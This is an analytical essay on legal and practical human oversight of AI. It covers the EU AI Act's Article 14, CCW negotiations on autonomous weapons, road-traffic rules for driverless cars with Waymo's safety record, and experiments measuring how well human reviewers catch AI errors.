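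Speeding up the process may reduce outside influence on it. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry had a positive outcome, with any comments left for the next version. If the oversight standard skips the vote, a civil society group that spots a weakness in it may have to wait for a revision. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

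### What counts as effective

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but does not define it. If overseers catch 40% of an AI system's errors at one hospital and 90% at another, the article gives no way to tell whether the first hospital's system meets the standard. Bauer argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that regulators can see whether a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could override the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks a provider can prove this ability only by promising to pay if things go wrong. But courts may not enforce a promise to pay far more than the client's loss.

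Defenders of the Act can reply that legislators left the term open because other institutions are better placed to define it. The standard can set out tests, and the Omnibus added Article 26 to the topics on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Bauer reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification already address empty approvals, since a system stays in the high-risk class if the person added to it cannot in fact overturn its output. Courts can settle hard cases, as the Court of Justice did when it looked past the bank's formal role in the SCHUFA case.

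The reply is persuasive about the method but less so about the pace. The GDPR had applied for five and a half years before the Court first interpreted Article 22 in the SCHUFA case, and a similar rule had been in EU law since 1995. At the same pace, the first major ruling on Article 14 would come in about 2033, when companies will have replaced most of today's AI systems.

Bauer is probably too pessimistic about what regulators can observe, because the ability to override can be at least partly measured with planted errors. There is no agreed pass mark for such a test. The mark could reasonably be higher for cancer scans than for exam marking, so a standard could set one for each field or require providers to justify their own.

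These arguments are weaker for a treaty that copies Article 14(4). MJIL Online accepts that the draft Act gave little detail on how to carry out oversight, but defends this by arguing that different sectors need different arrangements. Most treaties have no standards bodies, inspectors or courts to supply the detail. Negotiators could partly compensate by requiring providers to test how many planted errors typical overseers catch, and to report the results to regulators in every country where they sell the system.

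## Weapons treaties and control over the use of force

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. States discuss autonomous weapons under another treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 a group of experts from its parties agreed on a text about human control of these weapons. The text calls for knowledge of a weapon's effects but omits earlier wording that would have required weapons to be explainable. In November the parties put off deciding whether the resulting rules will be binding.

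### The convention and its consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus. In 2024, references to "nominal human input", which could have covered a person who only presses a button on request, were removed from a draft even though most delegations had supported them. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, a newsletter from the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, Panama protested that the group "cannot just give preference to one very small group of states".

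The talks began with an expert meeting in May 2014. In 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which they have reconvened every year since. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could both accept this mandate. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then revised a "rolling text" over three years, which included 30 days of formal meetings.

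### What the experts agreed

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and In den Bosch presented it to the parties the following week. According to an automatic transcript of the speech in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with "international law applicable in armed conflict". It also lists measures for reducing risks throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood".

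These requirements call for functional understanding. Before using a weapon against tanks in a forest, for instance, an army must be able to find out how often the weapon hits tanks there and what else it might hit, but nobody has to know how its software tells a tank from a tractor. The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) listed tests, realistic simulations, and training for commanders and operators as the means of gaining this functional understanding.

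Under that version, states should ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". On 3 September 2026, In den Bosch explained why the wording had changed, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new text would ensure only that the weapon "can be understood". The drawback is that the new wording, like the tracing condition's "in a position to understand", does not require any commander to understand the weapon.

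The text applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. According to another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch put the group's understanding of this definition on record just before the adoption. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If officers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a "specific group of targets" themselves, but a weapon that looks for any member of a class, such as any tank, still counts as autonomous.

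The report creates no legal obligations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing law, and said the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. Other governments supported the text because they wanted it to become the basis of one.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

The December 2025 draft did not contain the words predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that participants in an online consultation in January 2026 objected to the absence of the first three. By July the draft required all four, but these stronger terms did not stay in the text for long.

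On 3 September, in den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms in this part of the text as agreed legal terms with a shared meaning. He had added clarifications to try to keep them. The next day, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the provisions on predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final report contains none of those four words and no longer refers to ethics or to the design and development of weapons. The organisation blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but does not say who objected to which word.

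Deleting the traceability requirement probably matters more than deleting the requirements for predictability and reliability. A commander who must anticipate a weapon's effects already needs a fairly predictable and reliable weapon, so those two requirements are still partly implied. Traceability usually means keeping records that let investigators reconstruct what a system did, and a commander can anticipate a weapon's effects without keeping such records.

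Explainability came closest to a requirement for mechanistic understanding. A strict reading would have ruled out most modern image classifiers, because nobody can fully explain their outputs, while a loose one might have allowed a plausible story from a second model, despite the weaknesses of such stories. A treaty would have had to define the term for the requirement to protect anyone.

Digital Watch reports that a November 2024 draft would have banned the use of autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement. By December 2025, a statement that such judgement and control "is needed" had replaced the ban. In the last week of talks, "context-appropriate" no longer qualified the main phrase, and under a separate paragraph states were to consider the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. In den Bosch's summary of the adopted report refers only to control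 and human judgement, without the adjective.

There is also some disagreement about which law the text covers. Human Rights Watch says the final version narrowed its scope from all international law to the laws of war. But the phrase that in den Bosch used, "international law applicable in armed conflict", could cover more than that. Norway had told the group that it took this phrase to include human rights law, to the extent it applies in war.

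### Human control or human judgement

For most of the talks, the phrase was "human judgement and control". In the last week, Robert in den Bosch proposed changing it to "control and human judgement", and delegations spent hours on the word order, as a second session transcript from the United Nations shows. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. It argued that people also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its limits and plan a mission. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean that a machine controls itself.

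The United States has long preferred the term "human judgement" to "human control". A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On this view, a person can make the important decision well before the weapon fires, and more automation can sometimes carry out that person's intention more accurately. For example, a missile that guides itself to a tank may be less likely to damage nearby houses than a shell aimed by a soldier.

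However, a person may be able to judge whether an attack is lawful without being able to control the weapon. Suppose a commander correctly judges that an attack will be lawful and launches the weapon, but a column of refugees then enters the area. The commander may see at once that the attack has become unlawful but have no way to stop it. Ireland therefore proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where a person may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people be able to act on a fresh judgement when the law calls for one.

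Norway's answer still allows air defence, because an officer can decide in advance that anything approaching a warship at missile speed is a threat. It is more restrictive for a weapon that stays in the air for hours over a road used by civilians. Pakistan explained the remaining difference with the United States well by distinguishing care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. A commander who took every care before the launch might still lack that capacity afterwards.

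### Whether existing law is enough

Russia holds that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, and told the parties in September that it saw no convincing argument for further bans or restrictions. It accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war.

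There is a reasonable case for letting each state choose its own form of human control. Whatever weapon they use, attackers must already distinguish civilians from military targets, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. No single form of control would suit both a torpedo and an air-defence gun. But if each state chooses its own form, there is no common minimum standard for criticising a weak one. Austria similarly warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

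Support for a treaty has grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, including a majority (70) of the CCW's 128 parties. These states do not all want the same treaty. Panama stresses that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible for a war crime, while Norway mainly wants people to remain able to direct and limit what a weapon does.

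The detailed measures behind the phrase "human control" may matter more than arguments over the phrase itself. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group Article 36 told an earlier session that the phrase is an "overarching shorthand" and needs specific rules on the context of use and on understanding the weapon. States also disagree about the force of those rules. Israel and Canada regarded the listed measures as tools to choose from according to circumstances, while the Red Cross regarded them as a minimum for every autonomous weapon.

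### The Red Cross case for a ban on unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Existing law requires attackers to direct attacks at military targets and limit harm to civilians, and the ICRC argues that they can do so only by anticipating what a weapon will do. It therefore considers a weapon indiscriminate if nobody can anticipate its effects.

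The ICRC told the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the July draft for banning the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

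No weapon is perfectly predictable, and Singapore reminded the group that the law judges a weapon by its expected use and does not demand perfect prediction. An artillery shell can miss by a long way, but gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter, and physics gives them good reason to expect a similar spread on the next battlefield. There is no such reason to expect an image classifier's error rate to hold outside the conditions in which it was tested. The ICRC's proposal therefore depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", and states would need to say what evidence is sufficient.

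The ICRC also wants two rules that go beyond predictability. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a machine may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and partly because police forces and armed groups could acquire such weapons. The other would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The July draft contained neither rule, although earlier versions included the second.

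### A loitering munition with an opaque classifier

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a commander sends one to destroy mobile air-defence radars. A neural network picks the target from the camera images, and nobody knows which features of a vehicle the network relies on. In tests, it misclassified one in a hundred civilian lorries as radar vehicles.

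UNIDIR (2022) distinguishes control through the weapon's parameters, through the environment of use and through interaction with people during use. The commander can set the target type to radar vehicles, confine the munition to a valley of 100 square kilometres, and have it shut itself down after 30 minutes. If 40 lorries are in the valley, the munition inspects all of them before it meets a real radar, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it attacks a lorry is

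1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

In a quarter of the valley with only ten lorries, the chance falls to about 10%. In an empty stretch of desert, it is practically zero. The network is equally opaque and inaccurate in all three places, but the expected harm is very different. The research panel iPRAW told the expert group that limits on time and space can reduce the harmful effects of autonomy but do not make the system more predictable.

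The calculation also depends on the lorries in the valley resembling those in the tests. Perhaps the network reacts to a metal frame on the back of a vehicle, and one test lorry in a hundred had such a frame for carrying ladders. The average error rate would still be 1%, but if a scaffolding company were based in the valley, the munition would almost certainly attack one of its lorries. The commander knows only the average error rate, and limiting the attack to a smaller area would not protect the scaffolders if they were inside it.

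The limits also differ in how much they depend on the network. A satellite receiver and a clock can enforce the limits on area and duration whatever the network does, as long as the enemy does not jam the navigation. The network itself enforces the limit on target type, so an order to attack only radars gives little protection if the network mistakes lorries for radars. Engineers can strengthen this limit with a separate sensor that permits an attack only when the target is emitting military radar signals. Israel's Harpy, an older loitering munition, finds its targets by such signals.

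A time limit also helps keep the commander's information about civilians current. Before launch, the commander may have checked the valley with a drone and seen no civilians near the radars. That check is fairly good evidence about the next 30 minutes but poor evidence about the next nine hours. Even within half an hour, a radar vehicle may park beside a school bus. The network could then identify its target correctly and carry out an attack that would be unlawful because of the children. The munition has no means of assessing that harm. An operator with a video link might call off the attack, but the ICRC (2019) noted that such an operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time and a working means of intervening, which a jammed radio link would remove.

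The limits thus restrict where and when the munition can strike, and because it has one warhead, it can strike at most once. Weapons that can strike repeatedly need a separate limit on the number of attacks. The December 2025 draft included this limit, but the chair's new proposal dropped it. In the final week, Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway called it a practical way to require new authorisation before a weapon continues.

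The machine still selects the object and the exact moment. The ICRC (2026) regards this as the defining problem of autonomous weapons, since users cannot know in advance exactly who or what the weapons will strike. In the desert, the commander could still satisfy a rule that effects must be anticipated and limited, since almost anything the munition might hit there is a military target. Using the same munition in a busy town would probably break the rule. A treaty based on effects could therefore allow an opaque weapon in one place and forbid it in another, but it would rely on commanders to judge where the weapon is allowed, and other states would find it hard to check the settings they chose.

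### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a "draft protocol" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The word "protocol" mattered because the CCW's protocols are binding. During the conference, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve meaningful human control.

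According to the legal news site Jurist, the parties gave the expert group a mandate to develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law was enough. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents whose resistance weakened the agreement. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

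Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Both views are defensible. The group may now draft an instrument, whereas before it could only formulate elements of one. But any party can still prevent the result from becoming binding, and states that oppose a treaty have little reason to decide sooner.

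The majority could also negotiate outside the CCW. A group of states dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on landmines agreed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Most states joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could restore the terms "predictable" and "traceable". It would probably not bind several of the states most able to build such weapons, though it might still influence what they are willing to be seen using.

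### Nuclear weapons

States have made non-binding commitments about nuclear weapons outside any treaty. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that called for human control and oversight of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia did not support it.

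The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not specify what information the decision is based on. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the error. Petrov needed to know what an attack would look like and to have a second source of evidence, but he did not need to know how the error arose. A president with a few minutes and only an AI system's assessment would formally control the decision but could not check the assessment in this way.

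## Road traffic treaties and the driver who must be in control

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a binding treaty written long before AI could drive, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it. As car makers automated more of the driving, states amended the convention twice, and a car can now satisfy it with nobody at the wheel. Instead of relying on a driver, governments approve the vehicle before it is used and check how it performs afterwards.

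### What the driver had to be able to do

The convention has been in force since 1977 and has 91 parties, according to the United Nations' official status record, *Convention on Road Traffic*. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be fit to drive and "at all times be able to control" the vehicle. Article 13 requires drivers to keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and carry out any necessary manoeuvre.

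These articles never required drivers to understand how their vehicles or animals worked. Article 8 also covers people who guide animals along a road, and nobody in 1968 could fully explain how an animal works. But the articles did assume that a person was present and paying attention, and automation put that in doubt. If a car brakes by itself in an emergency, it is not obvious that the driver is still in control.

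### The amendments of 2016 and 2022

Under the first amendment, in force since March 2016, a system that influences how a vehicle is driven is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it either meets international technical rules for vehicles or can be overridden or switched off by the driver. Technical compliance could therefore already replace the driver's power to intervene, although the car still needed a driver.

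Article 34 bis went further. Under the wording in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), the requirement to have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international instrument and domestic law on its operation. Such a system exercises "dynamic control", which includes steering, changing speed, monitoring the road and planning manoeuvres. The amendment thus defines control as a set of tasks that a machine can perform. It entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

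The new article applies only within the territory of the state whose rules the system meets, so a driverless car that is legal in Germany gains no right to drive in France. It lets a machine replace the driver but sets no minimum standard, so each state decides how good the machine must be and who is responsible for it. Germany's 2021 law requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the car remotely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity" legally responsible for how a car drives itself. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, explains that this entity is the organisation that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation.

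States could change this treaty while the weapons talks stalled partly because amending it does not require consensus. The UN Secretary-General circulates a proposed amendment, which passes unless at least a third of the states reject it within a year. Silence counts as acceptance. A state that rejects an amendment is not bound by it, so it has less reason to block the change for others.

### Automated lane keeping

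Regulation 157 was the first UN technical rule for cars that drive themselves. It was made under a separate 1958 agreement on vehicle approval. According to the United Nations, the regulation entered into force in January 2021 and applies in 57 parties to the agreement. Most of these parties use type approval, in which one party's authority examines a model before anyone may sell it and the others recognise that authority's decision.

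The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The 2023 version raised the speed limit from the original 60 km/h to 130. While the system is active it does all the driving, but the driver can override it at any time. If it meets a situation it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings, it signals the driver to take over and shuts off any film on the car's display. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which may bring it to a stop.

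The original 2020 text put some of the required behaviour into numbers. If a slower car cuts in, and its sideways movement was visible in time, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact, in seconds, is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula describes a car that reacts after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the self-driving car is 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. It must therefore not hit a car that cuts in 15 metres ahead, while a collision with one that cuts in 8 metres ahead may be excusable. An inspector can test this on a track with a dummy car and a stopwatch, without knowing anything about the network.

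Systems that only assist the driver fall under other rules, such as the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Drivers using these systems remain responsible and must keep watching the road.

### Two new rules in 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. No regulator could write a formula for everything that happens on a city street. According to the session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects regulatory documents, the new rules rely more on how manufacturers manage safety, argue for it and monitor it than on strict pass-fail tests.

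The rules on automated driving systems come in two texts because they fall under two agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for parties to the 1958 agreement, including the EU and Japan, and binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates. A country that decides it cannot adopt one must give its reasons in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

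Regulation 185 was still not in force in early December, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. China has described a national regulation based on the global text, with more detailed provisions. The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving, and the law firm Sidley expects that it "almost certainly" will not copy the UN text into its regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

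### What replaces the driver

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in a European city under Regulation 185 must first describe the taxis' operating conditions, including the streets, speeds, weather and light. It must also run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, from development to use on the road, and have internal and outside auditors check the system.

The company then tests the taxi in simulation, on a track and in real traffic. It must show that the simulation is credible, because a taxi that avoids simulated pedestrians may not avoid real ones if the simulated ones never hesitate or turn back. It compiles the results into a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the taxi avoids pedestrians a careful driver would have avoided. The argument could divide this claim into situations, such as a child stepping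 out from behind a parked van, and the evidence would be the test results for each. The approval authority reviews the case and may demand further tests.

Once the taxis are in service, an onboard device records safety-related data. The company must monitor the fleet, investigate dangerous events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards. In 2022 the UN working party on automated vehicles took the view that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects the features that the authority approved, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Without this approval, a new network could be judged safe on the record of a different one.

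None of these steps requires anyone to explain how the neural network turns camera images into a decision to brake. Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer's documents to give access to the system's "basic design" and show how it connects to the rest of the car, which is far less than mechanistic understanding. The authority relies instead on functional understanding, and on institutional oversight rather than a person overseeing the system from the driving seat.

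The rules' weak point is that they require the taxi to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver without quantifying that standard. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers are asked to explain how they determine and apply the standard, and no method is presumed better than the others. A company can therefore help choose how its own product is judged. An expert authority could reject a poor choice, but ITF warns that the necessary skills are concentrated in the private sector. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than the "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)). At least two rounds of amendments should follow, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

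### Explaining a crash

Some experts want more than certification. The ITF recommends designing AI systems so that people can learn how specific inputs led to specific decisions, because an unexplained risk may recur. Balcombe (2023), in *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, uses the example of Molly, a girl hit by a vehicle while crossing the road alone. If the vehicle was driving itself and nobody saw the crash, her family will depend on the vehicle's data to find out what happened.

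A good recorder could show whether the car detected Molly, when it did so and when it braked. The recorder under Regulation 157 has the narrower purpose of establishing how the system and the driver interacted, and so who was driving. That would help little if the car were empty. The 2026 rules require data on the system's performance, so they keep the traceability that the experts on autonomous weapons removed from their text.

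Even a complete recording might not show why the network mistook Molly for a shadow. Engineers could replay the images with a brighter coat or a different background to see when the network recognises her, then retrain it and test it again. Understanding the network's mechanics would be most useful here, because retraining can correct the mistake in the tested images without removing its cause.

### Waymo's record

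Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has produced the best evidence so far on how such vehicles perform. The evidence comes from the United States, which is not a party to the 1968 convention and where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It therefore provides little information about UN type approval, but a good deal about measuring and correcting a system already on the road.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars had been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but NHTSA requires incident reports for automated vehicles, so outsiders can check part of it. Even if Waymo had overestimated the human crash rate by a factor of two, its cars would still have been involved in 64% fewer injury crashes.

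The figures are much less informative about deaths. American roads see a little more than one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause about three over this distance, too few to measure a reduction precisely. ITF adds that simple comparisons between machines and humans can miss changes in who bears the risk. If cyclists were the victims in 5 of the 100 human crashes but in 8 of the 18 machine crashes, they would be worse off even though total crashes had fallen by 82%. The "comparable human drivers" also include some who are drunk or drowsy, whereas the UN standard is a careful driver.

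On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways. Several of its cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Hardly any careful driver would do that. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so the incidents would not have changed its injury statistics. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, while its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one of them still had no fix.

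California was able to ban the cars from the roads where they had failed without understanding the network or knowing why they failed. Allowing them back is harder, because someone has to show that the fault is gone, not just that it has stopped appearing. The American regulator may cover work zones in new voluntary guidance, but the comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

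Because a whole fleet runs the same software, one fault can affect thousands of cars at once, while a drunk driver endangers only the people nearby. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amending the new UN rules to require an emergency recovery plan for such failures (GlobalAutoRegs).

### Where the model could be copied

Road traffic suits this model unusually well. Half a million rides a week provide evidence quickly, and a century of human driving provides a baseline. Crashes are hard to hide because police, hospitals and insurers record them. A single crash seldom hurts more than a few people, so a regulator can learn from early failures while the harm is still tolerable. It can then order a recall or take the whole fleet off the road.

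Software that decides benefit claims meets only some of these conditions. It is in constant use and an agency can switch it off, but wrongful and rightful refusals look the same in the statistics. A government could expose the errors by having officials decide a random sample of cases themselves, without seeing the software's answers. A human rights treaty could require this even if it left all other decisions to the software.

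The road traffic approach suits autonomous weapons less well. Armies use them irregularly, against enemies who try to deceive them, and the army that made a mistake may hold the best evidence of it. No outside authority can recall another state's weapons. Developers of frontier AI can count many everyday errors, but some of the harms that governments fear most have never happened, and even one occurrence could be unacceptable. No one can recall a model once its parameters are free to download.

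## How well human overseers catch errors

Regulators could approve driverless cars partly because they can count crashes. Most other rules on human control still depend on a person noticing when a machine is wrong and acting on it. Researchers have tested how often people manage this, usually on tasks where the experimenters know the right answers. In some experiments reviewers removed most of a system's errors, but in others they did worse than the system would have done alone.

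### Automation bias and its causes

In its strict sense, automation bias means accepting a machine's output even though other available information shows it to be wrong. For example, a pharmacist might dispense the dose on the screen although the patient's chart, open on the same desk, mentions a kidney disease that rules it out. Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, defines it as a propensity to favour suggestions from automated systems, which could also describe someone who sensibly follows a system that is usually right. The strict sense is more useful for judging oversight.

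Overseers miss errors partly because errors are rare. If a system is right 99 times in 100, an overseer who checks everything spends nearly the whole day confirming correct answers and is tempted to stop looking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about this for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A heavy workload also discourages careful checking, because a thorough check of one case takes time from the next.

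Fear of blame can also discourage people from overruling a machine. A bank employee who overrules the software's refusal of a loan will have to explain the decision if the borrower defaults. If the employee accepts a wrong refusal, the bank loses a good customer and probably never finds out. Agreeing is therefore often safer for the employee, although they may still take the blame if the software fails badly, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

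The EU's AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Even a good on-screen warning can fail if an employer allows overseers only ten seconds per case.

### Pressure of time and money

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested two kinds of pressure on 302 online workers. Each worker judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing advice from an AI. The experimenters chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. For some reviews, workers earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. For others, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, or had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

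The time limit slightly lowered accuracy and made participants more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the AI's advice was wrong. Participants took about 20 seconds on average, so they rushed more than they needed to. One admitted relying on the AI's decision in the timed cases.

When people judging whether hotel reviews were fake risked losing money, they spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Penalties for mistakes may therefore do little to improve oversight. However, people can barely tell fake reviews from genuine ones (earlier work put their accuracy at about 55%), so taking more care could not help much. A doctor who can recognise a fracture might gain more from slowing down.

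### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Medical experiments test people who know the task. In one crossover study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for tears in a knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read the same scans with and without AI help, two weeks apart. AI help raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%.

The clinicians still made 290 errors with the AI's help. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had read the scan correctly alone but misread it with the AI, which was also wrong. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

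This share is probably somewhat too high. In about 0.8% of the 8,000 readings, or roughly 64, a clinician who had been wrong alone gave the right answer when the AI was wrong. The AI's wrong diagnosis is very unlikely to have caused these improvements, so clinicians evidently read some hard scans differently from one occasion to the next. This variation may also explain some of the 132 errors.

The same data are also good evidence for human review. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and the clinicians gave the right answer in two thirds of those. When the AI was right, they gave a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. The clinicians and the AI together were therefore more accurate than the AI alone.

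The AI misled senior specialists an average of 1.6 times over the 200 scans, compared with 4.5 times for clinicians without training in sports medicine. Low-confidence diagnoses still misled people, even though the researchers had told everyone before the test not to rely on the AI when its displayed confidence was low. The 20 clinicians who were interviewed all denied that the AI had misled them.

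### People with AI against the better of the two

The clinicians did better with AI than people usually do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the differences as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that tasks scored in different ways can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

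The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI system was right about 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews, and the combination reached 69%, below the AI. On the birds, people alone scored 81%, and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

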